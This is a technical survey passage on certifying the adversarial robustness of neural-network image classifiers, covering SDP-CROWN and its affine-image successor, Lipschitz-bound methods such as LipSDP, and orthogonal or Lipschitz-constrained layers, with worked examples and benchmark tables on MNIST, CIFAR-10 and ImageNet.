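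SDP-CROWN optimises one λ per layer along with the slopes α, using 300 gradient steps. The largest network in the experiments has 62,464 ReLUs in six layers, so the method adds six parameters. A dense semidefinite matrix with one row per ReLU would have almost four billion entries.

In the small network with output −r − s from the discussion of bound propagation, the inputs to the second hidden layer lie in a ball of radius 2 around zero. For this ball, the new offset gives the exact minimum, −√2. Bound propagation reaches that value only with the tighter hidden ranges.

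### The 2025 comparison

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, using one Tesla V100 GPU. The branch-and-bound tools were limited to 300 seconds. The table shows verified accuracy and average time per image for six of the networks. "PGD" is the upper bound on accuracy from attacks, and "Lipschitz" is a simple bound that multiplies the spectral norms of the layers.

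| Network | L2 radius | PGD | SDP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | β-CROWN | α-CROWN | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5%, 2.5 s | 41%, 173 s | 36%, 302 s | 1.5%, 1.2 s | 29% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5%, 12 s | 19.5%, 248 s | 16%, 257 s | 0%, 17 s | 77.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5%, 88 s | 0%, 309 s | 0%, 307 s | 0%, 66 s | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5%, 16 s | 3%, 290 s | 3%, 193 s | 0%, 8.7 s | 33% |
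| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5%, 10 s | 35.5%, 96 s | 35.5%, 63 s | 24.5%, 5.8 s | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5%, 73 s | 6%, 286 s | 5%, 289 s | 2.5%, 47 s | 47.5% |

Other methods beat SDP-CROWN on only one of the nine networks, the MNIST MLP, which is fully connected and has 200 ReLUs. The full semidefinite relaxation verified 53%, one point below the PGD bound, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other eight networks. GCP-CROWN and β-CROWN also beat SDP-CROWN on the MLP, because branching can still settle many cases with only 200 ReLUs.

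Keeping the exact ball in a linear-relaxation solver helped much less than the new offset, as expected from the worked network. The solver verified 9% on the MLP and 24.5% on CNN-C, where α-CROWN also verified 24.5%.

### Networks trained to have small spectral norms

The strongest objection to these results is that Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine networks to suit this kind of verification. After training each network normally, they trained a new copy from scratch to imitate its outputs, with a penalty on the copy's spectral norms. They did this so that the networks would have some L2 robustness to prove. However, SDP-CROWN builds its hidden balls from the same spectral norms, so the penalty also makes those balls tight.

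The penalty also helps the Lipschitz bound. SDP-CROWN verified 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points more than the Lipschitz bound across the nine networks, and its lead over α-CROWN was much larger on most of them. The gap to the Lipschitz bound was smallest on MNIST ConvLarge, where the Lipschitz bound needed about a second.

The retraining also lowers accuracy. In their 2026 paper on affine-image propagation, Chiu and colleagues tested the same architectures without the penalty. MNIST ConvSmall is 87.5% accurate with the penalty and 98.5% accurate without it, but the product of its spectral norms rises from 1.14 to 1,132 when the penalty is removed. At a radius of 0.15, the larger product allows the scores to change by about 170, so the Lipschitz bound is too loose to prove robustness.

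The 2026 experiments confirm much of the objection. On five networks without the penalty, the original SDP-CROWN verified between 9% and 42% of images, while the PGD bounds were between 53% and 98.5%. On one of these networks, BICCOS, a branch-and-bound tool with cutting planes, verified more images than SDP-CROWN. Still, SDP-CROWN verified far more than α-CROWN, which verified at most 5% on any of the five, and the Lipschitz bound verified none.

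### Geometric loss

The 2026 paper separates two sources of looseness. Geometric loss occurs when a verifier encloses the true set of hidden inputs in a larger, simpler set. Functional loss occurs when the verifier's linear function is not the best possible one over that larger set. At a single layer, α-CROWN has only geometric loss, because its best linear function reaches the true minimum over the box it uses as the enclosing set.

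SDP-CROWN's ball reduces the geometric loss only if the weight matrix stretches all directions by similar amounts. We can unbalance the worked network's weight matrix without changing its function, 1 − |x1| − |x2|, by replacing ReLU(x1) with nine copies of itself, each with an output weight of −1/9, and doing the same for ReLU(−x1). A change in x1 then affects 18 neurons, while a change in x2 affects only two. The spectral norm rises from √2 to √18, about 4.24, so the hidden ball has a radius of 4.24ρ. The ball therefore allows the input of ReLU(x2) to reach 4.24ρ, although the true input never exceeds ρ.

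| Set that encloses the hidden inputs | Offset | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Box | −2ρ | 0.5 |
| Ball | −3.16ρ | 0.316 |
| Ball and box together | −1.94ρ | 0.515 |
| The exact set | −1.41ρ | 0.707 |

The ball alone is now worse than the box. The 2025 paper describes two extensions that can help in such cases. One replaces the ball with an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which has a separate width for each neuron. The other intersects the ellipsoid with the box. Here all 20 neurons have the same range, so the separate widths make no difference, and the intersection recovers little of the difference between the ball and the box.

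A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which an axis-aligned ellipsoid can enclose only loosely. The 2026 paper measures the excess width by the condition number, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any direction divided by the smallest. After each neuron is rescaled by its width, the enclosing ellipsoid is too wide by exactly this factor in the direction the matrix stretches least. The factor is √18/√2 = 3 in the example and has no upper limit in general.

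### The affine-image constraint

The successor, affine-image SDP-CROWN, avoids the enclosure by also keeping the equation that produced the hidden inputs:

z = Wx + b, with x in the ellipsoid from the previous layer

This describes the hidden inputs exactly at the first layer, because x lies in the original L2 ball. At later layers the set for x is an approximation, so any looseness in that set carries over, but the weight matrix adds none.

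The offset changes in one important way. The original method has a single λ for the whole layer, because the ball limits only the plain sum of the squares. The new method gives each neuron its own λ_j and limits the weighted sum

λ1(z1 − ẑ1)² + … + λm(zm − ẑm)²

Since z − ẑ = W(x − x̂), this sum is a quadratic function of the change in the input. For an input ball of radius ρ, it can be at most the largest eigenvalue of the matrix M = ρ²·Wᵀdiag(λ)W. Let σ be any number that is at least this eigenvalue. Leaving out the terms for the box and the enclosing ellipsoid, the offset is

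h = −½ · [σ + Σ_j (φ_j²/λ_j − λ_jẑ_j²)]

with φ_j as before, except that it uses the neuron's own λ_j. The proof is the same as for the original theorem, with the weighted sum in place of the plain one. In the example with copies, giving ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2) nine times the λ_j of each copy balances the two directions. The offset is then −√2·ρ, and the certified radius is the exact 0.707.

### Avoiding the dense matrix

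The condition that σ be at least the largest eigenvalue of M is a semidefinite constraint, because it holds exactly when σI − M is positive semidefinite. M has one row per input and is usually dense, so enforcing the constraint exactly at every gradient step would take too long. The original SDP-CROWN in effect replaces every λ_j with the largest one and uses the spectral norm of W, which causes the loss in the example.

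The new method uses a simpler test, scaled diagonal dominance. It picks a positive number l_i for each input and requires, for every row i,

σ ≥ M_ii + Σ_(j≠i) (l_j/l_i)·|M_ij|

Gershgorin's theorem then implies that no eigenvalue of M exceeds σ. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has a largest eigenvalue of 5. With equal scaling, the row totals are 3 and 6, so σ has to be 6. With l = (1, 2), both totals are 5, so σ can equal the largest eigenvalue.

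The verifier optimises the l_i together with the slopes and the λ_j. If no entry of M is negative, some scaling brings σ as close as desired to the largest eigenvalue of M. Negative entries can leave a gap because the test uses absolute values. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere has a largest eigenvalue of 3, but no scaling brings σ below 4.

The test suits convolutional layers because they make M sparse. The entry of M for two pixels can be non-zero only if some convolution window contains both, so with a 4 × 4 window each pixel interacts with at most a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. For an MNIST image, M then has fewer than 40,000 non-zero entries out of about 615,000, and the graphics processor computes only these.

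The construction also covers input balls under any p-norm with p ≥ 1. For p above 2, each input i has its own σ_i, and the offset contains the q-norm of the list of σ_i, where 2/p + 1/q = 1. This q-norm is the sum of the σ_i for L∞ and their Euclidean length for L4. The formula is simple even for the L3 ball, where exact answers can involve sums of square roots, because the method needs only a lower bound. For p below 2, the new constraint uses the same formula as L2, so it is no tighter even though the ball is smaller. The paper reports experiments for L2 only.

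### Functional loss and free slopes

The original SDP-CROWN bound also loses some tightness when the hidden ball is not centred at zero, because its slopes come from lines fitted to each neuron's own range, while the worst input in the ball depends on all the neurons together.

In the worked network with x̂ = (0.2, 0.1), near the exact radius of 0.495, bound propagation gives ReLU(x1) a slope of −0.70 and ReLU(x2) a slope of −0.60, because x1 starts farther from zero. But the strongest attack changes both inputs equally, and the best slope for both neurons is −0.61. Using −0.61 for these two neurons and −0.39 for ReLU(−x1) and ReLU(−x2) raises the certified radius from 0.483 to the exact 0.495.

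The 2026 method optimises the slopes along with everything else. This needs no new theorem, since the 2025 theorem holds for every choice of slopes. The 2025 paper mentions that the slopes could be optimised freely, but its method used inherited ones.

Free slopes probably explain most of the improvement on the nine networks with small spectral norms. Both versions use the same hidden balls on these networks because the balls are already nearly tight, yet the new version verified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more. The largest gain was on the MNIST MLP, from 32.5% to 44%.

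### Results without the training penalty

The five networks without the penalty are the best test of the new method. Three were trained adversarially and two were trained normally. The experiments used RTX 4090 graphics processors and limited branch and bound to 150 seconds. Times are again averages per image.

| Network | L2 radius | PGD | New method with branch and bound | New method alone | Original SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
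|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 86.5%, 27 s | 69%, 10 s | 42%, 8 s | 30.5%, 112 s |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5%, 7 s | 90.5%, 4 s | 33%, 8 s | 3.5%, 147 s |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5%, 40 s | 51.5%, 21 s | 34.5%, 7 s | 25%, 104 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 49%, 49 s | 39.5%, 25 s | 9%, 8 s | 13.5%, 123 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 42%, 43 s | 37.5%, 21 s | 14.5%, 7 s | 13.5%, 116 s |

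Without any branching, the new method verified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more than the best earlier tool on each network. In these experiments it applies the affine-image constraint only at the first layer, so much of the gain comes from describing a single layer accurately. The paper's plots of average margin bounds for reduced versions of the method show that freeing the slopes tightens the original bounds, adding the affine-image constraint tightens them further, and optimising the l_i tightens them again.

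Branch and bound adds another 4.5 to 17.5 points. The search comes from β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beta-CROWN* to avoid slow linear-programming solvers. The new method changes only how the verifier bounds each branch. It optimises the λ_j and l_i before the first split and keeps them fixed, so it does the slow matrix computation only once. Optimising them again in each branch would tighten the bounds but take longer.

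The gap to the PGD bound is 2 points on the adversarially trained MNIST network and 11 to 14.5 points on the other four. It is unclear how many of these undecided images are robust. On the nine networks with the penalty, the gap is at most 2 points. For example, verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ConvLarge rises from 63.5% with the original method to 70.5%, against a PGD bound of 72.5%.

The 2025 paper reports that the full semidefinite relaxation proved 53% of the images robust on the MNIST MLP, or 106 of 200. The 2026 paper reports a PGD bound of 50.5%, or 101 images, for the same network and radius. At least five images therefore seem to be both certified and broken by an attack, and neither paper explains this. The two runs may have used slightly different settings, or the certificates may have relied on a solver's rounded numbers.

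The new results weaken the case for training with the penalty. On the MNIST ConvSmall architecture, the adversarially trained network has a verified accuracy of 96.5% at radius 0.25, while the network trained with the penalty has 84.5% at radius 0.3. The radii differ, but the network trained with the penalty classifies only 87.5% of the images correctly, so its verified accuracy could not reach 96.5% at any radius.

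The main open question is how well the new method works on larger networks. The 2026 experiments include no large network without the penalty. None of the five networks has more than 6,244 ReLUs, and CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, which has ten times as many, had the penalty. Larger networks usually have more layers, and the affine-image constraint cannot undo looseness from earlier layers. The method also supports only ReLU networks so far.

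## Lipschitz bounds: from products of norms to networks built to be certifiable

The verifiers in the previous sections must run again for every input and radius. A Lipschitz bound is one number for the whole network, and certifying an input then takes only one forward pass and one division. The simplest such bound certified nothing on the five networks that Chiu and colleagues trained without a spectral-norm penalty. But Lipschitz bounds now give some of the strongest L2 certificates, because researchers can now build networks for which even a crude bound is nearly exact.

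### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the vector of all the scores has Lipschitz constant L, so that its Euclidean change is at most L times the change in the input. The margin over a rival class is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the margin changes by at most √2·L·‖x − x̂‖. If m is the smallest margin at x̂, the answer is therefore safe whenever

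‖x − x̂‖ < m/(√2·L)

The example network outputs a margin, 1 − |x1| − |x2|, so its certified radius at the origin is 1/L. The true L is √2, which gives the exact radius of 0.707. If the same network had two scores, 1 − |x1| − |x2| and 0, the general formula would give only 0.5, because the second score is constant. The formula is exact again if the scores are plus and minus half the margin. A verifier can avoid this loss by bounding each margin directly.

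A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a bound on L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

They also extend the formula to other distances by replacing √2 with 2^(1/q), where the q-norm is the dual of the norm that measures the change. The denominator is L for L1 and 2L for L∞, with L measured in the matching norm. The formula is as simple for L∞ as for L2, but good values of L are much harder to obtain for L∞.

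Under L2, the Lipschitz constant of a layer's weight matrix is its spectral norm. A rotation mixes its inputs but has spectral norm 1, so the product of the constants for ten rotations is also 1. Under L∞, a matrix's constant is its largest row sum of absolute weights, which is √2 for a rotation by 45 degrees. Multiplying the constants of ten such rotations gives 32, but their composition is a quarter turn, whose L∞ constant is 1. Only matrices that reorder coordinates or flip their signs preserve the L∞ length of every vector, so a layer that mixes its inputs must shrink or stretch some changes under L∞.

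Converting an L2 certificate to an L∞ certificate does not help much, because it divides the radius by √n, where n is the input dimension. On CIFAR-10, a certified L2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.65/255, less than one step of a colour value.

### Multiplying the spectral norms

The stretch factors multiply from layer to layer, as they do for SDP-CROWN's hidden balls, so the simplest bound on L is the product of the layers' spectral norms and the activations' Lipschitz constants. A ReLU's constant is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that a sigmoid's is 1/4, although some papers used 1, which makes the bound four times as large for every sigmoid layer.

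The hidden layer of the worked network stretches every input by √2, as before. The output weights are four −1s, a vector of length 2. The product is

L ≤ 2 · √2 ≈ 2.83

and the certified radius is 0.354, half the exact value.

The bound is loose because the layers' worst cases cannot occur together. The output layer stretches its input by a factor of 2 only if all four ReLU outputs change equally, but x1 and −x1 move in opposite directions. At any input off the axes, only one ReLU in each pair is active. If we keep only the two active neurons, the hidden layer has a spectral norm of 1 and the output weights have length √2, so the product is the true constant. In a deep network, a similar mismatch can occur between any two neighbouring layers, and the overestimates multiply.

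Even an exactly computed L can certify too small a radius, because it has to hold everywhere, including far from x̂. Subtracting 10·ReLU(x1 − 5) from the worked network's margin changes nothing within distance 5 of the origin, so the exact radius at the origin is still 0.707. But beyond x1 = 5 the margin now falls at a rate of about 11, so the certified radius at the origin drops to 0.09.

### LipSDP: using the slopes of the activations

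The product bound uses only the fact that a ReLU cannot enlarge a change in its input. Its output also never decreases as its input increases. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) combines the two facts in a semidefinite program called LipSDP.

Compare two inputs to the network. Let Δx be the difference between them, Δs_i the resulting change in neuron i's input and Δz_i the change in its output. The slope Δz_i/Δs_i lies between 0 and 1, so

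Δz_i(Δs_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0

This holds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. For a network with one hidden layer, let W be the hidden weights and V the output weights, so that Δs = W·Δx and the output changes by V·Δz. The goal is to show that ‖V·Δz‖² never exceeds L²‖Δx‖². As in the S-procedure, LipSDP gives each neuron's inequality a weight t_i ≥ 0 and looks for weights such that

‖V·Δz‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + 2·Σ t_i·Δz_i(Δs_i − Δz_i) ≤ 0

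for all vectors Δx and Δz, whether or not the network can produce them. The sum is never negative for the real network, so dropping it leaves the desired bound. Let T be the diagonal matrix with the t_i on its diagonal. The condition then says that the following matrix is negative semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is never positive:

```
[ −L²·I        Wᵀ·T      ]
[  T·W      Vᵀ·V − 2·T   ]
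```

L² and T both appear linearly in the matrix, so an SDP solver can find the smallest L² for which some T satisfies the constraint. With more layers, the matrix has one block per layer and T has one entry for every hidden neuron.

For the worked network, every t_i can be 2. Let a and b be the changes in x1 and x2, and let p, q, r and s be the changes in ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). Multiplying everything out confirms that

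2(a² + b²) − (p + q + r + s)² = 4[p(a − p) + q(−a − q) + r(b − r) + s(−b − s)] + 2(a − p + q)² + 2(b − r + s)² + (p + q − r − s)²

The slope inequalities make the square bracket zero or positive, and the other terms on the right are squares. The size of the output change, |p + q + r + s|, is therefore at most √2 times that of the input change. So LipSDP gives L = √2 and the exact radius of 0.707. It also gives the exact radius at (0.2, 0.1), which SDP-CROWN with inherited slopes narrowly missed.

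This success depends on the signs of the output weights. If we change the weights of ReLU(−x1) and ReLU(−x2) from −1 to +1, the margin becomes the affine function 1 − x1 − x2, whose true constant is again √2. But LipSDP assumes only that each slope is between 0 and 1, so its bound must also hold for a network whose activations all have slope 1. That network has the margin 1 − 2x1 − 2x2 and a constant of 2.83, so LipSDP does no better here than the product bound.

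The same point weakens a claim in the LipSDP paper. For MNIST networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that their bound was close to the spectral norm of V·…·W, the product of all the weight matrices. They treat this norm as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant and conclude that LipSDP is nearly exact. But for ReLU networks the norm can exceed the true constant, as in the example, where the norm is 2.83 and the true constant is 1.41. The comparison does show that LipSDP is close to the best possible bound that relies only on the activation slopes being between 0 and 1.

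LipSDP is also slow on wide networks. With one hidden layer, the running time rose from 5 seconds for 500 neurons to 12 minutes for 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues split a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds, which also took about 12 minutes but loses some accuracy at every cut. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, divided the large matrix condition into smaller ones without losing accuracy, which helps most with deep networks.

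### The error in the most accurate variant

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version of LipSDP with a non-diagonal T, whose off-diagonal entries compare pairs of neurons. They presented it as the most accurate variant, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this version is wrong.

The variant assumes that for any two neurons i and j,

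(Δz_i − Δz_j)(Δs_i − Δs_j − Δz_i + Δz_j) ≥ 0

Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input of another rises from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1. The left-hand side is then (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5, so the inequality fails. (Pauli and colleagues print −2 for twice this quantity, which should be −3, but the counterexample stands.)

The section on semidefinite relaxations used a similar inequality to compare the values of two neurons at a single input. That version is correct because both neurons use the same activation function. LipSDP instead compares changes in neurons' values, and its proof shifts each neuron's starting point to zero. After this shift, neurons with different starting points no longer share the same function.

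Pauli and colleagues give as a counterexample the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which closely follows a cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and has a steepest slope of about 0.93. Any positive L, however small, satisfies the faulty condition for this network, so the method would certify any radius. The method is sound with a diagonal T, and Fazlyab and colleagues used diagonal versions for their main MNIST comparison.

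### Bounds without a solver

Any T that satisfies the matrix condition gives a valid bound, so a verifier can use a formula for T instead of searching for the best one. ECLipsE-Fast does this by going through the layers in order and giving all the neurons in a layer the same weight. Like the product bound, it needs one spectral norm per layer, but each layer's shared weight depends on the layers before it.

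Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that ECLipsE-Fast sets each layer's weight without using the layers that follow. They multiply this weight by a factor c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. For the worked network, the formula gives L = 2/√c, which is 2 at c = 1 and approaches the exact value √2 as c approaches 2. When the margin is 1 − x1 − x2, the best choice is c = 1.

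| Margin | Centre x̂ | Product of norms | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − \|x1\| − \|x2\| | Origin | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1 − \|x1\| − \|x2\| | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.247 | 0.35 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 1 − \|x1\| − … − \|x20\| | Every coordinate 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1 − x1 − x2, from four ReLUs | Origin | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.707 |

Syed and Hu also derive formulas that give each neuron its own weight. One of them replaces a spectral norm with sums of absolute values, using the same theorem of Gershgorin as affine-image SDP-CROWN. There is no general rule for which formula gives the tightest bound, but all of them are valid, so a verifier can compute several and keep the smallest result. Syed and Hu report that this improved on ECLipsE-Fast across a range of architectures. However, no method of this kind can give a tighter bound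 than LipSDP, and the true constant may itself be large if the network was not trained for a small L.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Reducing L during training does not necessarily increase the certified radii. For example, dividing the last layer's weights by ten divides both L and the margins by ten, so the radii stay the same. The training loss has to reward large margins relative to L.

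GloRo networks do this with an extra class that means "not certified". Brau and colleagues describe its score as the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants. If the scores are 3, 1 and 0 with L = 1, the extra class scores 2.41 for ε = 1, which is below 3, so the certificate holds. For ε = 1.5 it scores 3.12, so the certificate fails. Because the extra class is never the correct label, an ordinary classification loss penalises the network whenever a certificate fails. The penalty depends on L, so training adjusts the spectral norms and the margins together.

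Later losses differ in which margins they emphasize. A common one subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's score during training, so that this score must exceed every other by at least that much. EMMA, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use in *LipNeXt* to train the strongest recent networks, requires the full margin only over classes whose scores are close to the correct one's. The loss for BRONet, a 2025 network, reduces the reward for margins that already exceed the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other images.

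LipSDP can also serve as the bound during training. Pauli and colleagues alternate between reducing the classification loss and solving a semidefinite program that keeps L small. This works for small networks, but it requires solving the program again in every round.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and there is no need to estimate L. The bound is most useful when the layers also avoid shrinking distances, since shrinking at every layer leaves small margins. Orthogonal matrices, which include rotations and reflections, preserve Euclidean distances. Gradient descent would quickly make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, so most methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into a suitable layer.

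| Method | Layer computed from θ | Effect on distances |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (SOC) | exp(θ − θᵀ) | Preserves them |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with A = θ − θᵀ | Preserves them |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Preserves them |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Preserves them |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | Never increases them |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹·ReLU(θᵀx + b) | Never increases them |

In two dimensions, the only nonzero entries of A are a and −a. The exponential turns A into a rotation by a radians, and the Cayley formula turns it into a rotation by 2·arctan(a), which is never exactly 180 degrees. More generally, as Luo and colleagues describe, the Cayley formula cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses any direction.

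SLL, short for SDP-based Lipschitz layer, takes the slope inequalities behind LipSDP and uses them to design a layer. Let G = θᵀθ, and let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of the absolute values in G. (The full version also rescales these sums, as in scaled diagonal dominance.) The proof that the layer never increases distances takes four steps:

1. For two inputs that differ by Δx, the ReLU inputs change by θᵀΔx. Call the change in the ReLU outputs Δz. The layer's output changes by Δx − 2θD⁻¹Δz.
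2. The squared length of this change is ‖Δx‖² − 4·Δxᵀθ·D⁻¹Δz + 4·ΔzᵀD⁻¹GD⁻¹Δz.
3. The slope inequalities, weighted by the entries of D⁻¹, say that Δxᵀθ·D⁻¹Δz is at least ΔzᵀD⁻¹Δz. The squared length is therefore at most ‖Δx‖² − 4·uᵀ(D − G)u, where u = D⁻¹Δz.
4. The term uᵀ(D − G)u is never negative, because |u_i·u_j| is at most (u_i² + u_j²)/2 and D contains the row sums of |G|. The output change is therefore no longer than Δx.

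For example, let θ have columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and D has diagonal entries 2 and 3. D − G has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so uᵀ(D − G)u = (u1 − u2)², which is never negative.

With θ equal to the identity matrix and no bias, the layer maps each x_i to x_i − 2·ReLU(x_i) = −|x_i|. Adding the two outputs and 1 gives the same margin function as the worked network, computed in a different way. The layer has Lipschitz constant 1 and the output weights (1, 1) have length √2, so the simple product is now exact and certifies a radius of 0.707.

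AOL, the almost-orthogonal layer, uses the same D. For the θ above, its matrix keeps one direction at full length and shrinks another to 41%. The shrinking would disappear if the columns of θ were orthogonal, and Hu and colleagues report that training moves AOL and SLL layers close to orthogonality. *LDLT ℒ-Lipschitz Network* (2025) applies the idea to a whole network at once. It factorises the network's matrix inequality into blocks and chooses the weights so that every block is positive semidefinite.

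Orthogonal layers are harder to build with convolutions, because a kernel whose weights form an orthogonal matrix does not generally produce a convolution that preserves lengths. One solution is to use a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency. The Cayley, LOT and BRO formulas can then be applied to each matrix, but the layer needs a Fourier transform in both directions, even after training. SOC approximates the exponential by applying a convolution several times and adding up the results. BCOP combines small orthogonal pieces into a single kernel, which runs as an ordinary convolution.

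Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some channels one pixel up, down, left or right, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels at each pixel. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a convolution on one channel preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The printed proof has a gap, and although the theorem is correct for kernels no wider than half the image, it fails for some wider ones. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths.

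LipNeXt also has no θ. Its optimiser moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, multiplying by a small rotation at each step. A few terms of the exponential series are accurate enough for such small rotations, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. This method let Hu and colleagues train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million.

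### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the current leading methods for L2 certification. The usual CIFAR-10 radii for Lipschitz networks are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Hu and colleagues collect the following results. The three columns before the last give verified accuracy, and the last shows whether training used extra images from a generative model.

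| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% | No |
| AOL, 2022 | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | No |
| SLL, 2023 | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | No |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% | No |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% | No |
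| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | No |
| Cayley layers, newer training | 68M | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% | Yes |
| BRO layers | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | Yes |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | Yes |

The choice of layer seems to matter less than the rest of the network and the training data. When researchers put Cayley layers into a newer network and trained it with generated images, certified accuracy at the smallest radius rose from 61.4% to 77.7%, and the results were within a percentage point of BRO's at every radius. LipNeXt's lead is clearest in ordinary accuracy and at small radii. At radius 108/255, it is only 1.3 points ahead of BRO, with more than seven times as many parameters.

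Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt network is more accurate than the smaller one but has lower verified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and adding generated images fixes it. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy, so each further gain requires doubling the set again.

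Results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are much lower. The standard radii are 36/255 and 1, and Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86M | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated images | 86M | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
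| LiResNet | 51M | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report a 3-point gain for LipNeXt at radius 36/255, but the gain is only half a point over BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt did not use such images here, so it might improve further with them. At radius 1, the gain is larger, 8 points over LiResNet, although LiResNet had about a fortieth of LipNeXt's parameters.

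Bigger networks may keep improving verified accuracy for a while. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised verified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Ordinary accuracy rose more, from 40.5% to 51.7%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve verified accuracy.

### The cost in accuracy and expressive power

Networks built to be certifiable are much less accurate than ordinary ones, so they are useful only where the guarantee is worth the extra mistakes. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers get more than 80% of images right, while the best LipNeXt network gets 57%. Requiring a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowers the same architecture's accuracy by another 16 points.

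Limiting L does not rule out any decision boundary. For two classes and any boundary, let the margin at x be the distance from x to the boundary, with a minus sign on the wrong side. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certificate is exact everywhere. So a network with L = 1 can in principle classify the training data as well as any other network, and certify every input up to its distance from the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe work on classifiers that aim for this function directly.

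Inside the diamond, the worked network's margin divided by √2 equals this distance exactly. Outside the diamond, it can be smaller than the distance. At (2, 0), the nearest boundary point is the corner (1, 0), at a distance of 1, but the scaled margin certifies only 0.707.

A better objection is that a network of ReLUs and matrices with spectral norm at most 1 cannot compute |x|, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. To keep a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, the network must preserve the full size of every change in its input. A ReLU that is off blocks any change that reaches it, so every neuron that carries part of the change must stay on. The network is then linear, unlike |x|.

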